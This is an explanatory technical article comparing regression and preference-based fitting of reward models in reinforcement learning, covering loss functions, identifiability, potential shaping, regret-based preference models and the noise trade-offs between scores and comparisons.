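# Fitting reward models by regression or by preferences: sparsity, noise and experimental control

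## What is a pretrained reward model, and why learn a reward that is already known?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error, using an algorithm that changes the program so that it does more of whatever led to a numerical reward. For a board game or a simulated robot, a programmer can usually write the reward as a few lines of code. Nobody knows how to write those lines for cleaning a table or giving a helpful answer, so researchers train a neural network to supply the reward, using behaviour that people have judged. This network is called a reward model, and it is pretrained if researchers fit it before they start training the program on its scores.

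Many experiments on reward models nevertheless use tasks where the true reward is already written in the code. Researchers can then fit the model in two ways. They can train the network to reproduce the true reward values, which is regression, or they can show it only which of two pieces of behaviour is better and train it to predict those preferences. The two methods can produce different learned rewards even when all the labels come from the same code.

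### The vocabulary, in one small gridworld

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) uses a task small enough to serve as a running example here. An agent (the program in training) moves around an 11-by-11 grid with one goal square. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 on every other step.

The *state* is the current position of the agent and the goal on the grid. An *action* is a move, such as one square to the left. A *transition* is a single step, usually written (s, a, s′) for the state before, the action and the state after. The *reward function* R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition. The *policy* is the agent's rule for acting. It assigns a probability to each possible action in each state, and training changes these probabilities.

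A trajectory is a whole run of states and actions. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) defines a trajectory's *return* as the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ^t, where t counts steps from zero and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the run ends when the agent reaches the goal. An agent that arrives on its tenth move has a return of 0.99^9, or about 0.91. One that arrives on its twentieth has about 0.83, and one that never arrives has 0. The best policy therefore takes the shortest path, even though the reward function does not include distance.

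A *segment* is a short run of consecutive steps from a trajectory. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used segments of one to two seconds, or 25 steps in its Atari games. In the gridworld, a five-step segment that ends on the goal has a total reward of 1, and nearly every other five-step segment has a total of 0. A reward that is zero on almost every step, like this one, is *sparse*. A reward equal to minus the distance to the goal would be *dense*, since it varies on most steps.

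### Fitting the model before the policy, or alongside it

A reward model takes a transition, a segment, or (for a language model) a prompt with a response, and outputs one number, which the training algorithm uses in place of the environment's reward. Lambert writes in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models from human feedback, that reward models in older reinforcement learning approximated the environment's exact reward, whereas those for language models usually capture how likely people are to prefer a given text.

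Researchers can fit the model once and freeze it, fit it in advance and keep updating it, or learn it alongside the policy from the start. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, ran versions of all three on a language model with nine billion parameters:

- **Offline.** They collected every preference label on responses from the initial policy, fitted the reward model, froze it, and only then trained the policy.
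- **Periodic.** After every 400 batches of 64 labels they gathered new responses from the latest policy. They then refitted the reward model on all the data so far and trained the policy again from its starting point.
- **Online.** They adjusted both networks a little after each batch of 64 labels.

On Atari, Christiano and colleagues took an intermediate approach, pretraining the reward model and then updating it throughout the run. They pretrained it for 200 passes over its early data before any reinforcement learning began, so that an untrained reward model would not damage the policy beyond recovery.

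Here, "pretrained" covers the frozen offline model, each round of the periodic scheme, and the initial training that Christiano and colleagues gave their Atari model, but not a model learned online from scratch. The literature seldom uses the word this way, and in work on language models it usually means something else. For instance, *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) uses "pre-training" for a large-scale stage before the reward model's own fine-tuning, whatever happens to the policy afterwards.

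The drawback of freezing the reward model is that, as the policy improves, the model has to score behaviour unlike anything in the data used to fit it. Asghari and colleagues found that all their alternatives did much better than the offline version. Their best one needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline result from 200,000. It also chose which pairs of responses to send for labelling, so updating the model doesn't account for all of the improvement.

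Freezing reward models makes it easier to compare ways of fitting them. If two models are fitted to the same data, frozen, and then used to train two initially identical policies, any difference in the outcome comes from how the models were fitted or from chance, which repeated runs can measure. In online learning, each reward model also influences the data it receives next, so the effect of the fitting method is harder to isolate.

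### Where the labels come from

The simplest source of labels is the *known task reward*, which papers also call the ground-truth reward. It is either the reward function written into the environment or the output of a checker, such as a program that tests whether a sum is right. Each label can be the reward for a single transition or the total reward for a whole segment. A reward model fitted by regression learns to predict these labels, usually by minimising squared error.

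People can supply numbers too. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built TAMER, in which a person watches an agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. A model predicts the person's signal for each state and action. The algorithm corrects the model according to the gap between each signal and the prediction, which is why the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes TAMER as a supervised regression problem. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It does not add up future approval, because the trainer is assumed to have considered where a move leads before rewarding it.

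Nine people trained Tetris agents this way, and by the third game the agents were clearing about 66 lines on average. The best automatic methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Knox and Stone hid the game's score from the agents and used it only to measure performance. Later experiments with known rewards repeated this design.

They also observed that the exact numbers need not be right. An agent that always takes the top-scoring action will behave the same under any model that ranks the actions correctly. It may therefore be possible to ask people for the ranking directly.

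Several groups had tried this on small problems by 2012. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to deep neural networks. Contractors watched two short clips and said which was better, that the clips were tied, or that they couldn't tell. The researchers said they preferred comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on simulated-robot tasks and on novel behaviours such as backflips. This was something they had noticed, and they gave no measurement of it.

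This reason also applies only to people. A program that computes labels from a known reward is perfectly consistent whether it outputs scores or comparisons, so using comparisons there needs a different justification, such as a network fitting them better than scores.

Computed comparisons are called *synthetic preferences*, and they can be computed by different rules. Christiano and colleagues always preferred the segment with the higher true reward and counted equal totals as a tie. Asghari and colleagues took their scores from a larger reward model trained on real human feedback, then drew each choice at random according to the Bradley-Terry model. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring one item over another is the logistic function of the difference in their total rewards.

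Suppose one gridworld segment reaches the goal (total reward 1) and another doesn't (total reward 0). The strict rule always prefers the first segment, while the Bradley-Terry rule prefers it with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73% of the time. So the choice of rule alone can make the preferences noisy, even when the reward has no noise.

### Why fit a model to a reward that code can compute?

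Researchers fit a model to a reward they already know to study the fitting itself. If they only wanted the agent to reach the goal square, there would seem to be little point, because the known reward is exact and can be used directly.

Reward learning is meant for tasks where nobody can write the reward down, which also means nobody can properly check the result. Christiano and colleagues could judge their backflipping robot only by looking at it. On standard games and robot tasks, they could hide the known reward from the agent, let it learn from comparisons, and then measure how much true reward it earned against an agent trained on that reward directly. When the true reward is available, Gleave and colleagues compare the learned reward function with it directly, using a distance that ignores differences that could never change the best policy.

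A known reward also helps with diagnosis. If an agent trained on a learned reward wanders around the grid and never finds the goal, the reward model may be wrong, or the reinforcement learning may have failed. Michaud and colleagues point out that the agent's behaviour alone is often not enough to tell which. An experimenter who knows the true reward can train a second policy on it with the same algorithm. If that policy also wanders, the algorithm is a likely cause. If it goes straight to the goal, the reward model is the more likely cause.

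An agent can also succeed even when its learned reward is wrong. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, so its behavior doesn't reveal the error. If A is removed, the same reward sends the agent to C, the outcome the user likes least.

Michaud and colleagues found a case of this kind in a version of their gridworld where the goal appeared at random in one of two corners. They fitted a reward model by regression on the true reward, using transitions from an expert policy, so the labels contained no errors. On the training task, the model's output closely matched the true reward. They then tested it on handmade transitions. When they deleted the goal from the grid, the model output a value close to 1, as if the agent had just reached the goal. When they added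 a second goal, it output roughly 0 for an agent standing on one of the two goals.

The network had apparently learned to give a reward whenever no goal was visible. That rule works on the training task because an agent standing on the goal covers it.

Policies trained on this learned reward earned almost the same return as policies trained on the true one, even in a grid with two goals, so watching the agents would not have revealed the difference between the rewards. But if the grid contained an object that deletes the goals, the learned reward would lead the agent straight to it.

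This is the best argument for studying learned rewards in their own right. Michaud and colleagues add a more speculative argument that goals may stay fairly simple while the policies that achieve them become ever harder to interpret, which would make mistakes easier to find in the reward. The premise is a conjecture, and their own network learned a rule they had not expected even though the correct rule was one line long. They could tell this rule was wrong only because they knew the correct one.

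### Three different things called variance

Papers on reward models use "variance" for at least three quantities. High values of two of them are bad, but a high value of the third is often good.

*Label noise* is error or randomness in the scores or preferences. Rewards computed from the gridworld's code have none, but human labels do. Christiano and colleagues allowed for it by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, even when one clip is obviously better. Scores can also drift. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, so that the same move earns less approval later, though they had not tested this.

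*Estimator variance* is how much the fitted reward changes when the data sample or the random seed changes. It can be large even with identical data. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports on ten language-model reward models trained under identical conditions, which scored responses on a scale of 1 to 20. The median variance of their scores for the same response ranged from 3.81 on chat prompts to 5.14 on safety prompts, a standard deviation of about two points.

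Some of that is harmless, since a model that scores everything two points higher implies the same preferences. Measuring only the gap between a good and a bad response removes such offsets, and left a mean variance of 2.37 on chat and 0.09 on reasoning. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the problem. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), 25 reward models had similar accuracy on data like their training data but disagreed much more on unfamiliar data.

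*Reward spread* is how much the reward differs between the behaviours that a policy currently produces. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls it "reward variance" and warns against confusing it with the variance of gradient estimates, another common meaning of "variance" in reinforcement learning. Some spread is necessary because, if everything the policy does receives the same reward, the algorithm has no basis for favouring one behaviour over another.

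In the gridworld, without discounting, the total reward of a beginner policy that reaches the goal in one run out of a hundred has variance 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the variance is 0.25. The reward function is the same in both cases, so the variance depends on the policy too. Doubling every reward also quadruples the variance, so comparing variances between reward models makes sense only after normalisation.

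For language models, Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the training time needed for a given improvement, proportional to spread to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in spread therefore raises the bound tenfold. This holds however accurately the reward model ranks responses, so a model that ranks every pair correctly can still train a policy very slowly. This complicates the diagnosis described above, because a policy that fails on a learned reward may have had a reward that ranked responses correctly but had too little spread for the policy to learn quickly.

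Learning a reward that is already known occasionally has a practical benefit. In some experiments, Razin and colleagues could have trained directly on the true reward, but a learned reward with more spread gave better results.

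## What does each method fit, and what does it leave undetermined?

Regression and preference fitting can use the same network and the same recorded behaviour. They differ in the labels and in the *loss*, the number that fitting minimises. Many different rewards can minimise the same loss, so two reward models can both fit their labels perfectly and still assign different rewards to the same step.

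### The three loss functions

Write r̂(s, a, s′) for the reward that the network predicts for a transition. Suppose the data contain N transitions, and the i-th has the true reward rᵢ. Regression on single transitions minimises the mean squared error:

(1/N) Σᵢ [ r̂(sᵢ, aᵢ, s′ᵢ) − rᵢ ]²

Each bracket is the difference between the predicted reward and the true reward. The loss is zero only if the network matches every label. If the labels are noisy, the best prediction for a transition is the average of its labels.

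Regression on totals uses one label per segment. Let G(σ) be the true total reward of a segment σ, and let Ĝ(σ) be the sum of the network's predictions over the steps of that segment. With M segments, the loss is:

(1/M) Σⱼ [ Ĝ(σⱼ) − G(σⱼ) ]²

The network still outputs a reward for every step, but the labels constrain only the sums of these rewards. Christiano and colleagues used this loss when they tested regression as an alternative to comparisons.

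Preference fitting also needs a rule that turns rewards into choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted probability that segment σ¹ beats segment σ² is:

P̂(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = 1 / (1 + e^−[Ĝ(σ¹) − Ĝ(σ²)])

The network then minimises the cross-entropy loss over all labelled pairs:

−Σ [ μ₁ log P̂(σ¹ ≻ σ²) + μ₂ log P̂(σ² ≻ σ¹) ]

The label (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the rater chose the first segment, (0, 1) if they chose the second, and (½, ½) for a tie. For a clear choice, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. The loss is close to 0 for a confident correct prediction, 0.69 for a probability of ½, and large for a confident mistake. For a tie, the loss is lowest when the two predicted totals are equal.

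Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change those predictions. Similarly, the preference loss depends only on differences between predicted totals.

### Three segments worth 0, 1 and 10

If three single-state segments have true rewards of 0, 1 and 10, regression recovers all three numbers, since any other prediction has a positive loss.

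Now suppose that a program compares each pair once and always prefers the higher reward. The labels say that the 10 beats the 1 and the 0, and that the 1 beats the 0. Here is the total preference loss for some candidate rewards:

| Predicted rewards | Loss over the three comparisons |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 10 (the true values) | 0.313 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 0.013 |
| 0, 10, 100 | 0.00005 |

The true values fit worst. Multiplying all the rewards by a larger number always lowers the loss, so fitting would scale them up without limit. If the range is fixed at 10, the loss is lowest when the middle reward is exactly halfway between the other two, whatever its true value. Error-free preferences therefore determine the order of the three segments but not the sizes of the gaps between their rewards.

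In practice, when labels contain no errors, a learned reward's scale mostly reflects training choices that limit it, such as a penalty on large network weights. Christiano and colleagues adjusted this penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

The missing information about the sizes of the gaps between rewards matters when the agent has to take risks. Suppose it can choose a certain outcome with a reward of 1, or a gamble with a 30% chance of a reward of 10 and a 70% chance of 0. The gamble is better because its average reward is 3. Under the learned rewards of 0, 5 and 10, the gamble still averages 3, but the certain outcome is worth 5, so the agent makes the wrong choice.

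Noisy preferences contain more information than error-free ones. If the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the 1 beats the 0 about 73% of the time, and the logarithm of the odds gives the true gap of 1. The same calculation works in principle for the gap of 9 between the 1 and the 10, but the 10 loses to the 1 only about once in 8,100 comparisons. In a sample of 1,000 comparisons, there is an 88% chance that it never loses, which makes the labels identical to error-free ones. If it loses once, the estimated gap is 6.9. The large gap is therefore much harder to estimate than the small one, which is one reason the two kinds of label require different amounts of data.

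This also assumes that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in reward grows. A rater who answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, would choose the 1 over the 10 about 5% of the time. Fitting the plain Bradley-Terry model to this rater's choices on only the 0-versus-1 and 1-versus-10 pairs would give rewards of about 0, 0.9 and 3.8. More data would not correct these estimates, because the plain model doesn't account for random answers.

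### Harmless differences: potential shaping and scale

Some changes to the reward that the labels can't detect also have no effect on the best behaviour. For a simple example with regression on segment totals, suppose every move on a grid leads to a neighbouring square, and the squares are coloured like a chessboard. If we add 5 to the reward for every move off a black square and subtract 5 for every move off a white one, every individual reward changes, but the total for any two-step segment stays the same because it contains one move of each kind. Labels for two-step segments therefore can't distinguish the new reward from the old one. Adding some three-step segments would reveal the change.

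If the task never ends, the chessboard change is an example of *potential shaping*. This means choosing a number Φ(s), called a potential, for every state, and changing the reward to:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the goal, and ignore discounting (γ = 1). Each move towards the goal then adds 1 to the reward, and each move away subtracts 1. An agent that starts ten squares from the goal gains 10 in total by the time it arrives, whichever route it takes, because a move back offsets each move away. The terms also cancel with discounting, since the potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Over a run that never ends, only −Φ of the starting state remains. The agent can't change where it started, so its best policies stay the same. If the run can end, the potential must be zero in the final states for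 this to hold.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged, because it multiplies every policy's expected return by that number.

Gleave and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that any addition to the reward other than potential shaping will, for some reward and some environment, make all the originally optimal policies suboptimal. They therefore compare rewards using a distance that removes the effects of shaping and scale but nothing else. They first cancel any potential by adding a correction to each reward, computed from that reward's averages over states and actions. They then take the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards, which does not depend on scale, and report √((1 − ρ)/2). The result is 0 for equivalent rewards and at most 1.

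One of their examples compares two rewards on a three-by-three grid, one of which includes a large penalty for falling off a cliff. If moves always succeed, both rewards have the same best policy. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for the cliff reward takes a safer row. The distance between the two rewards is 0.27, which reflects a difference that nobody could see by watching agents on the non-slippery grid.

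### What unlimited labels would settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) characterizes which rewards remain possible given unlimited labels, assuming a finite environment and a known discount factor. The table gives the paper's results for totals and comparisons, with single-transition labels added at the top.

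| Labels | What unlimited labels leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| True reward of every possible transition | Nothing that can occur |
| True totals of whole runs from a starting state | Potential shaping, with zero potential at every starting state |
| Bradley-Terry choices between segments of any length | Nothing that can occur |
| Bradley-Terry choices between whole runs from a starting state | Potential shaping, with the same potential at every starting state |
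| Error-free choices between segments of any length | At least the scale, and in some environments any change that keeps zero at zero and preserves the order of the single rewards |

In every row, the labels also do not determine the reward for transitions absent from the data. This is a problem in practice. For example, the gridworld network of Michaud and colleagues made its mistakes on grids the expert never encountered.

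Noisy choices determine more about the reward than error-free ones. As in the three-segment example, error-free choices reveal only the order of the segments, but how often a rater picks the worse segment also reveals the size of the reward gap. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. The scale of the learned rewards comes entirely from the assumed noise. If raters are twice as sensitive to reward differences as the model assumes, the learned rewards come out twice as large.

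The third row may also overstate how much preference learning determines. It allows comparisons between segments of different lengths, even between a single step and an empty segment, which show whether a step is better than nothing. Experiments normally compare segments of equal length. If every segment has k steps, adding a constant c to every reward adds ck to both totals and leaves their difference unchanged. Equal-length comparisons therefore can't determine that constant, or anything that the totals themselves leave undetermined. Regression doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant would shift every prediction away from its label.

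### When an added constant is harmful

Whether the constant matters depends on how episodes end. Gleave and colleagues note that in a discounted task that never ends, adding c to the reward at every step is the same as potential shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state, so it is harmless. It is also harmless if all episodes have the same number of steps, since every policy gains the same amount.

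Adding a constant c to the reward at every step is harmful if the agent's behaviour affects when the episode ends. In the gridworld from the previous section, the goal is worth 1, γ is 0.99, and the episode ends when the agent arrives. An agent next to the goal can step in and receive 1 + c, or it can stay away forever and receive c + 0.99c + 0.99²c + …, which sums to 100c. If c is more than about 0.0101, or about 1% of the goal's value, the agent gets more reward by staying away. Comparisons between equal-length segments cannot detect this error.

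A negative constant causes the opposite problem. If a walking robot's episode ends when it falls over, and every step has a negative reward, the best policy may be to fall over at once.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) report that preference-fitted rewards performed catastrophically in grid tasks with variable episode lengths until the researchers added a workaround for this ambiguity. This happened whether the preferences came from people or from a program. One way to remove the ambiguity is to let some segments run past the end of an episode and fix the reward there at zero. Adding a constant to the other rewards then changes the segments' totals by different amounts, so the constant can be inferred from the comparisons.

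The more common solution is to give every episode the same length. Knox and colleagues suspect that this practice is partly a response to the free constant. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes for a different reason. Ending an episode when the robot falls over gives the agent information about the task, even if it never sees the reward. They replaced those endings with a penalty, which the reward model had to learn. In Atari, they stopped telling the agent when a life or a game had ended, so it experienced one continuous episode.

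### Why researchers normalise preference-fitted rewards

Comparisons don't determine the additive constant and only weakly determine the scale, so two preference-fitted models can agree on every comparison and still output very different numbers. One might score three segments 0, 1 and 2, and another 50, 51 and 52. These numbers usually affect reinforcement learning. For instance, larger rewards can produce larger policy updates and can outweigh a fixed exploration bonus.

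Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted and rescaled the learned rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. They also trained several reward networks and normalised each one before averaging them, because otherwise the network with the largest scale would have had the most influence on the average.

Normalisation picks a constant for convenience, and that constant need not be the right one. Suppose the true reward is −1 on every step until the agent reaches the goal. A model that has learned this perfectly outputs −1 everywhere, and subtracting the mean turns every reward into 0. The agent then gains nothing by reaching the goal sooner, or at all. Subtracting the mean is safe when episodes have a fixed length. When lengths vary, normalising a regression-fitted reward this way would discard a constant that its labels had correctly determined.

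### Do preferences express total reward or good decisions?

Everything so far assumes that a rater's choice depends on the total reward within each segment, which Knox and colleagues call the *partial return*. A programmer can make this true when a program computes the preferences. Whether it is true of people is an empirical question, and Knox and colleagues argue that it is not.

One of their examples is a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. In one segment the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose between them at random. In another example, one segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall, and a second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first segment has the higher partial return, because the scrape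 is penalized and the crash into the wall hasn't happened yet.

Their alternative is that people prefer the segment with less *regret*, meaning the one that is closer to optimal behaviour. Let V*(s) be the highest total reward that an agent can expect from state s onwards. For a segment that starts in s₀ and ends in sₖ, in a task without chance or discounting, the regret is:

regret(σ) = V*(s₀) − [ G(σ) + V*(sₖ) ]

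A segment's regret is the best return available from its start, minus the reward the agent collected and the best return still available from its end. Suppose both segments on the grid start five steps from the goal, so V*(s₀) is −5. The agent that moves closer collects −2 and can get at best −3 from there, so its regret is 0. The other collects −2 and can get at best −7 from there, so its regret is 4. The regret model puts the difference in regret into the same logistic function as before and predicts that people choose the first segment about 98% of the time. When outcomes depend on chance, regret compares the expected value of each action with that of the best action, so an unlucky outcome doesn't make a good decision look bad.

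Knox and colleagues prove that regret preferences are *identifiable*, meaning that any reward function that best fits unlimited preferences has the same optimal policies as the true one. An optimal segment has zero regret and every other segment has more, so the optimal segments rank highest. These segments show which actions are optimal in each state, which is enough to construct the optimal policies. The proof works whether or not the preferences are noisy.

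They also prove that partial-return preferences can fail this test in three ways:

- **Variable episode lengths.** An added constant can change the optimal policy without changing any preference.
- **One-step segments.** The discount factor has no effect on the preferences, so the preferences can't reveal it, and the optimal policy may depend on it.
- **Error-free preferences.** The order of the segments may not be enough, as in the gamble above. It can fail even without chance. Suppose an agent can leave by an exit that costs 10, or by a two-step detour. If each detour step costs 4, the detour is better, and if each costs 6, the exit is better. Comparisons of single steps come out the same in both cases, because each detour step is cheaper than the exit.

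Skalse and colleagues found that noisy choices based on partial return determine the reward completely. This is compatible with the results above because they allow segments of different lengths and take the discount factor as given, which removes the first two problems. Their result for error-free choices agrees with the third.

Knox and colleagues only require the learned reward to produce the right optimal policies in the environment where the preferences were collected. But Skalse and colleagues prove that labels computed from the values of actions, as regret is, can leave the reward almost unconstrained in a new environment where actions have different consequences. This holds only if the reward is a function of the next state as well as the current state and action. So regret preferences are better for finding the best policy in a given task, but with enough noisy comparisons of varied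 lengths, partial-return preferences constrain the reward itself more.

To test the two models with limited data, Knox and colleagues generated 100 grid tasks in which a delivery van has to reach its destination, randomizing each grid's size, contents and reward values. For each task, they used each model to generate preferences between random three-step segments, then inferred the reward from those preferences with a learning algorithm that assumed the same model. They computed the best policy for the learned reward directly, so failures of reinforcement learning could not affect the result. They counted a policy as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1.

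The regret model produced near-optimal policies in more of the tasks than the partial return model at every dataset size, with and without noise. The difference in average return was statistically significant at the 5% level in 86% of the comparisons. Since each model learned from preferences generated by that same model, the results show how informative regret preferences would be if people gave them, but not whether people do. These episodes also end at different times, which makes them difficult for partial return.

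They tested the second point on people. They taught paid online workers the rules of one delivery task, with rewards expressed as dollars, then collected 1,812 preferences from the 50 of 143 workers who passed their checks. The regret model predicted these choices better, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The difference is real, but neither model describes people's choices very well. The researchers had deliberately picked many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the gap might be smaller on ordinary pairs.

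When trained on roughly 20 to 90 of these human preferences, the regret model reached near-optimal behaviour more often than the partial-return model. With a few hundred or more, both models always reached it. The researchers had collected a second batch of preferences specifically to improve the partial-return model, and without that batch it did worse than a random policy.

The main drawback of the regret model is the amount of computation it needs. Regret depends on the best possible behaviour under the reward, and the reward changes throughout fitting, so calculating it exactly would mean solving the whole task again at every step. Knox and colleagues approximated regret using a set of policies prepared in advance. This was slower than the partial-return method, and the loss was unstable during fitting. Their learned reward was only a weighted sum of six known features, and they left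 the extension to deep networks for future work.

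## How noisy is the learned reward, and where does the noise come from?

Experiments have a limited number of labels, so the learned reward has some error even when labels could determine the reward in principle. The size of the error depends partly on how much information each label provides. Two accurate scores provide more information about a pair of items than one comparison does, but people's scores are often inaccurate.

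### How much one label reveals about a reward gap

*Fisher information* measures how precisely labels let us estimate a quantity such as Δ, the gap between the total rewards of two segments. It is high when a small change in Δ would make the observed labels much more or less likely. Formally, it is the squared derivative of the log-probability of a label with respect to Δ, averaged over the possible labels. Information from independent labels adds up, so with n labels that each have information I, the standard error of a good estimate is roughly 1/√(nI) when n is large.

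Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better segment wins with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−Δ). The derivative is 1 − p if it wins and −p if it loses, so the information in one comparison is:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This is largest when p is ½, where it equals 0.25.

Suppose a rater scores two segments separately, and each score is the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise with variance s². The difference between the scores has variance 2s², so its Fisher information about the gap in true reward is 1/(2s²), regardless of the gap's size.

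For two equally good segments, one comparison is as informative as two scores when 1/(2s²) = 0.25, or s ≈ 1.4, where s is the noise in each score. If the segments are 4 units apart, p is 0.982 and the comparison's information is only 0.018. Two scores are then as informative as the comparison at s ≈ 5.3, even though their noise is larger than the gap between the segments.

| True gap | Better segment wins | Information in one comparison | Score noise s at which two scores are level | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
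|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1.4 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 1.6 | 20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 2.2 | 38 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 5.3 | 230 |
| 9 | 99.99% | 0.00012 | 64 | 32,000 |

When one segment is clearly better than the other, it wins nearly every comparison, which is why the gap of 9 in the earlier example was so hard to estimate. But a handful of comparisons is enough to show which segment is better.

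This calculation weighs one comparison against two scores. If every label costs the same, we could collect two comparisons instead of two scores. For a single pair of equally good segments, the point where the two methods are level then falls to s = 1.

### Noise-free labels do not give a noise-free reward

When a program computes the scores from a known task reward, s is zero and two labels give the gap exactly. Preferences computed from the same reward contain no information that the scores lack. So regression has the advantage on label noise whenever the true reward is available. But a reward fitted by regression can still be wrong for three other reasons.

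One source of noise is finite data. Suppose one transition in 500 reaches the goal in a gridworld. A random sample of 1,000 transitions has a 14% chance of containing no successes, and in that case a network that outputs 0 everywhere would fit every label perfectly.

Another source of error is limited network capacity. The least-squares straight line through the reward r = x², for x between 0 and 1, is too low by 1/6 at both ends. More data won't fix this, even if the data is exact, and every random seed gives the same error.

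The third source of noise is imperfect optimisation. Training starts from random weights and usually stops before it reaches the lowest possible loss, so two runs on identical data can learn different rewards.

In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward network's shortfall in predicting preferences, when it is fitted to preference data, is at most twice the error from the finite sample, plus the error of the best network of that size. They assume that training finds the network that fits the sample best, so the bound excludes optimisation error.

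They also tested the trade-off by fitting networks with between 64 and about 20 million parameters to 16,384 synthetic comparisons, with 50 repeats for each size. As the networks grew, regret (the true reward lost by taking the action that the learned reward ranks highest) first fell and then rose, although a broad range of sizes came close to the minimum. The comparisons were random draws from a preference model, so the largest networks may have been fitting label noise. Exact regression labels might allow larger networks before regret rises.

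The choice of which pairs to compare also adds error to preference data. If raters compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C, the estimated gap between A and C contains the errors of both comparisons. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives the worst-case squared error for d items and n comparisons. It grows as d²/n if the comparisons cover all pairs evenly or all involve one central item. If the items form a chain and raters compare only neighbours, it grows at least as fast as d³/n. For 100 items, the chain's error is about a hundred times larger, ignoring constants.

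These results assume a separate reward for each item. A neural network also learns about an item from similar ones, which should weaken the effect. Scores on a common scale avoid the effect because each one measures its item directly.

### When people compare more accurately than they score

The argument that comparisons can't contain more information than scores holds for a program. It would also hold for people if they compared two things by scoring each one and checking which score was higher. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They gave each task to 100 workers and randomly assigned each worker either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. They converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could measure errors the same way for both groups.

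| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
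| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Workers were more accurate when comparing items than when scoring them in all seven tasks, so people evidently don't compare two items by first scoring each one. The tagline and search-result tasks had no correct answers, so the errors there measure disagreement between workers. The times are less conclusive, because workers give one answer per pair when comparing and two when scoring.

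A lower error rate doesn't guarantee a better reward, since each comparison also carries less information than a score. To test this, Shah and colleagues estimated the underlying quantities from the answers of five randomly chosen workers of each type, and repeated this 100 times for three of the tasks. For city distances, the average squared error from comparisons was about half that from scores (0.17 against 0.33). It was slightly lower for piano notes (0.44 against 0.51) and slightly higher for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350), but both of these differences are small compared with the variation between repeats. Comparisons also recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

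But before measuring the squared error, the researchers rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1. This assumes the range is already known, which removes one of the main advantages of scores.

The theory assumes independent Gaussian noise, no differences between raters, a known noise level and a known limit on the size of the true values. If n labels are spread evenly over d items, the average squared error per item for scores is ds²/n, where s² is the variance of the noise in the scores. For comparisons, the error is proportional to d/n times the variance of their noise, times a factor that depends on how large the true values are relative to that noise. Both errors scale with d/n, so which method is better depends on the noise levels and not on the size of the dataset.

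The theorem is much less useful for finding the threshold. Even in the best case, its upper and lower bounds for comparisons differ by a factor of 400,000. As a more practical test, Shah and colleagues suggest collecting a few labels of each kind on items with known answers and estimating the noise from those.

### Raters who drift

Scores are noisy partly because raters use the scale differently. One rater's 6 may be another's 8, and a rater may become stricter during a session, as Knox and Stone suspected their Tetris trainers did.

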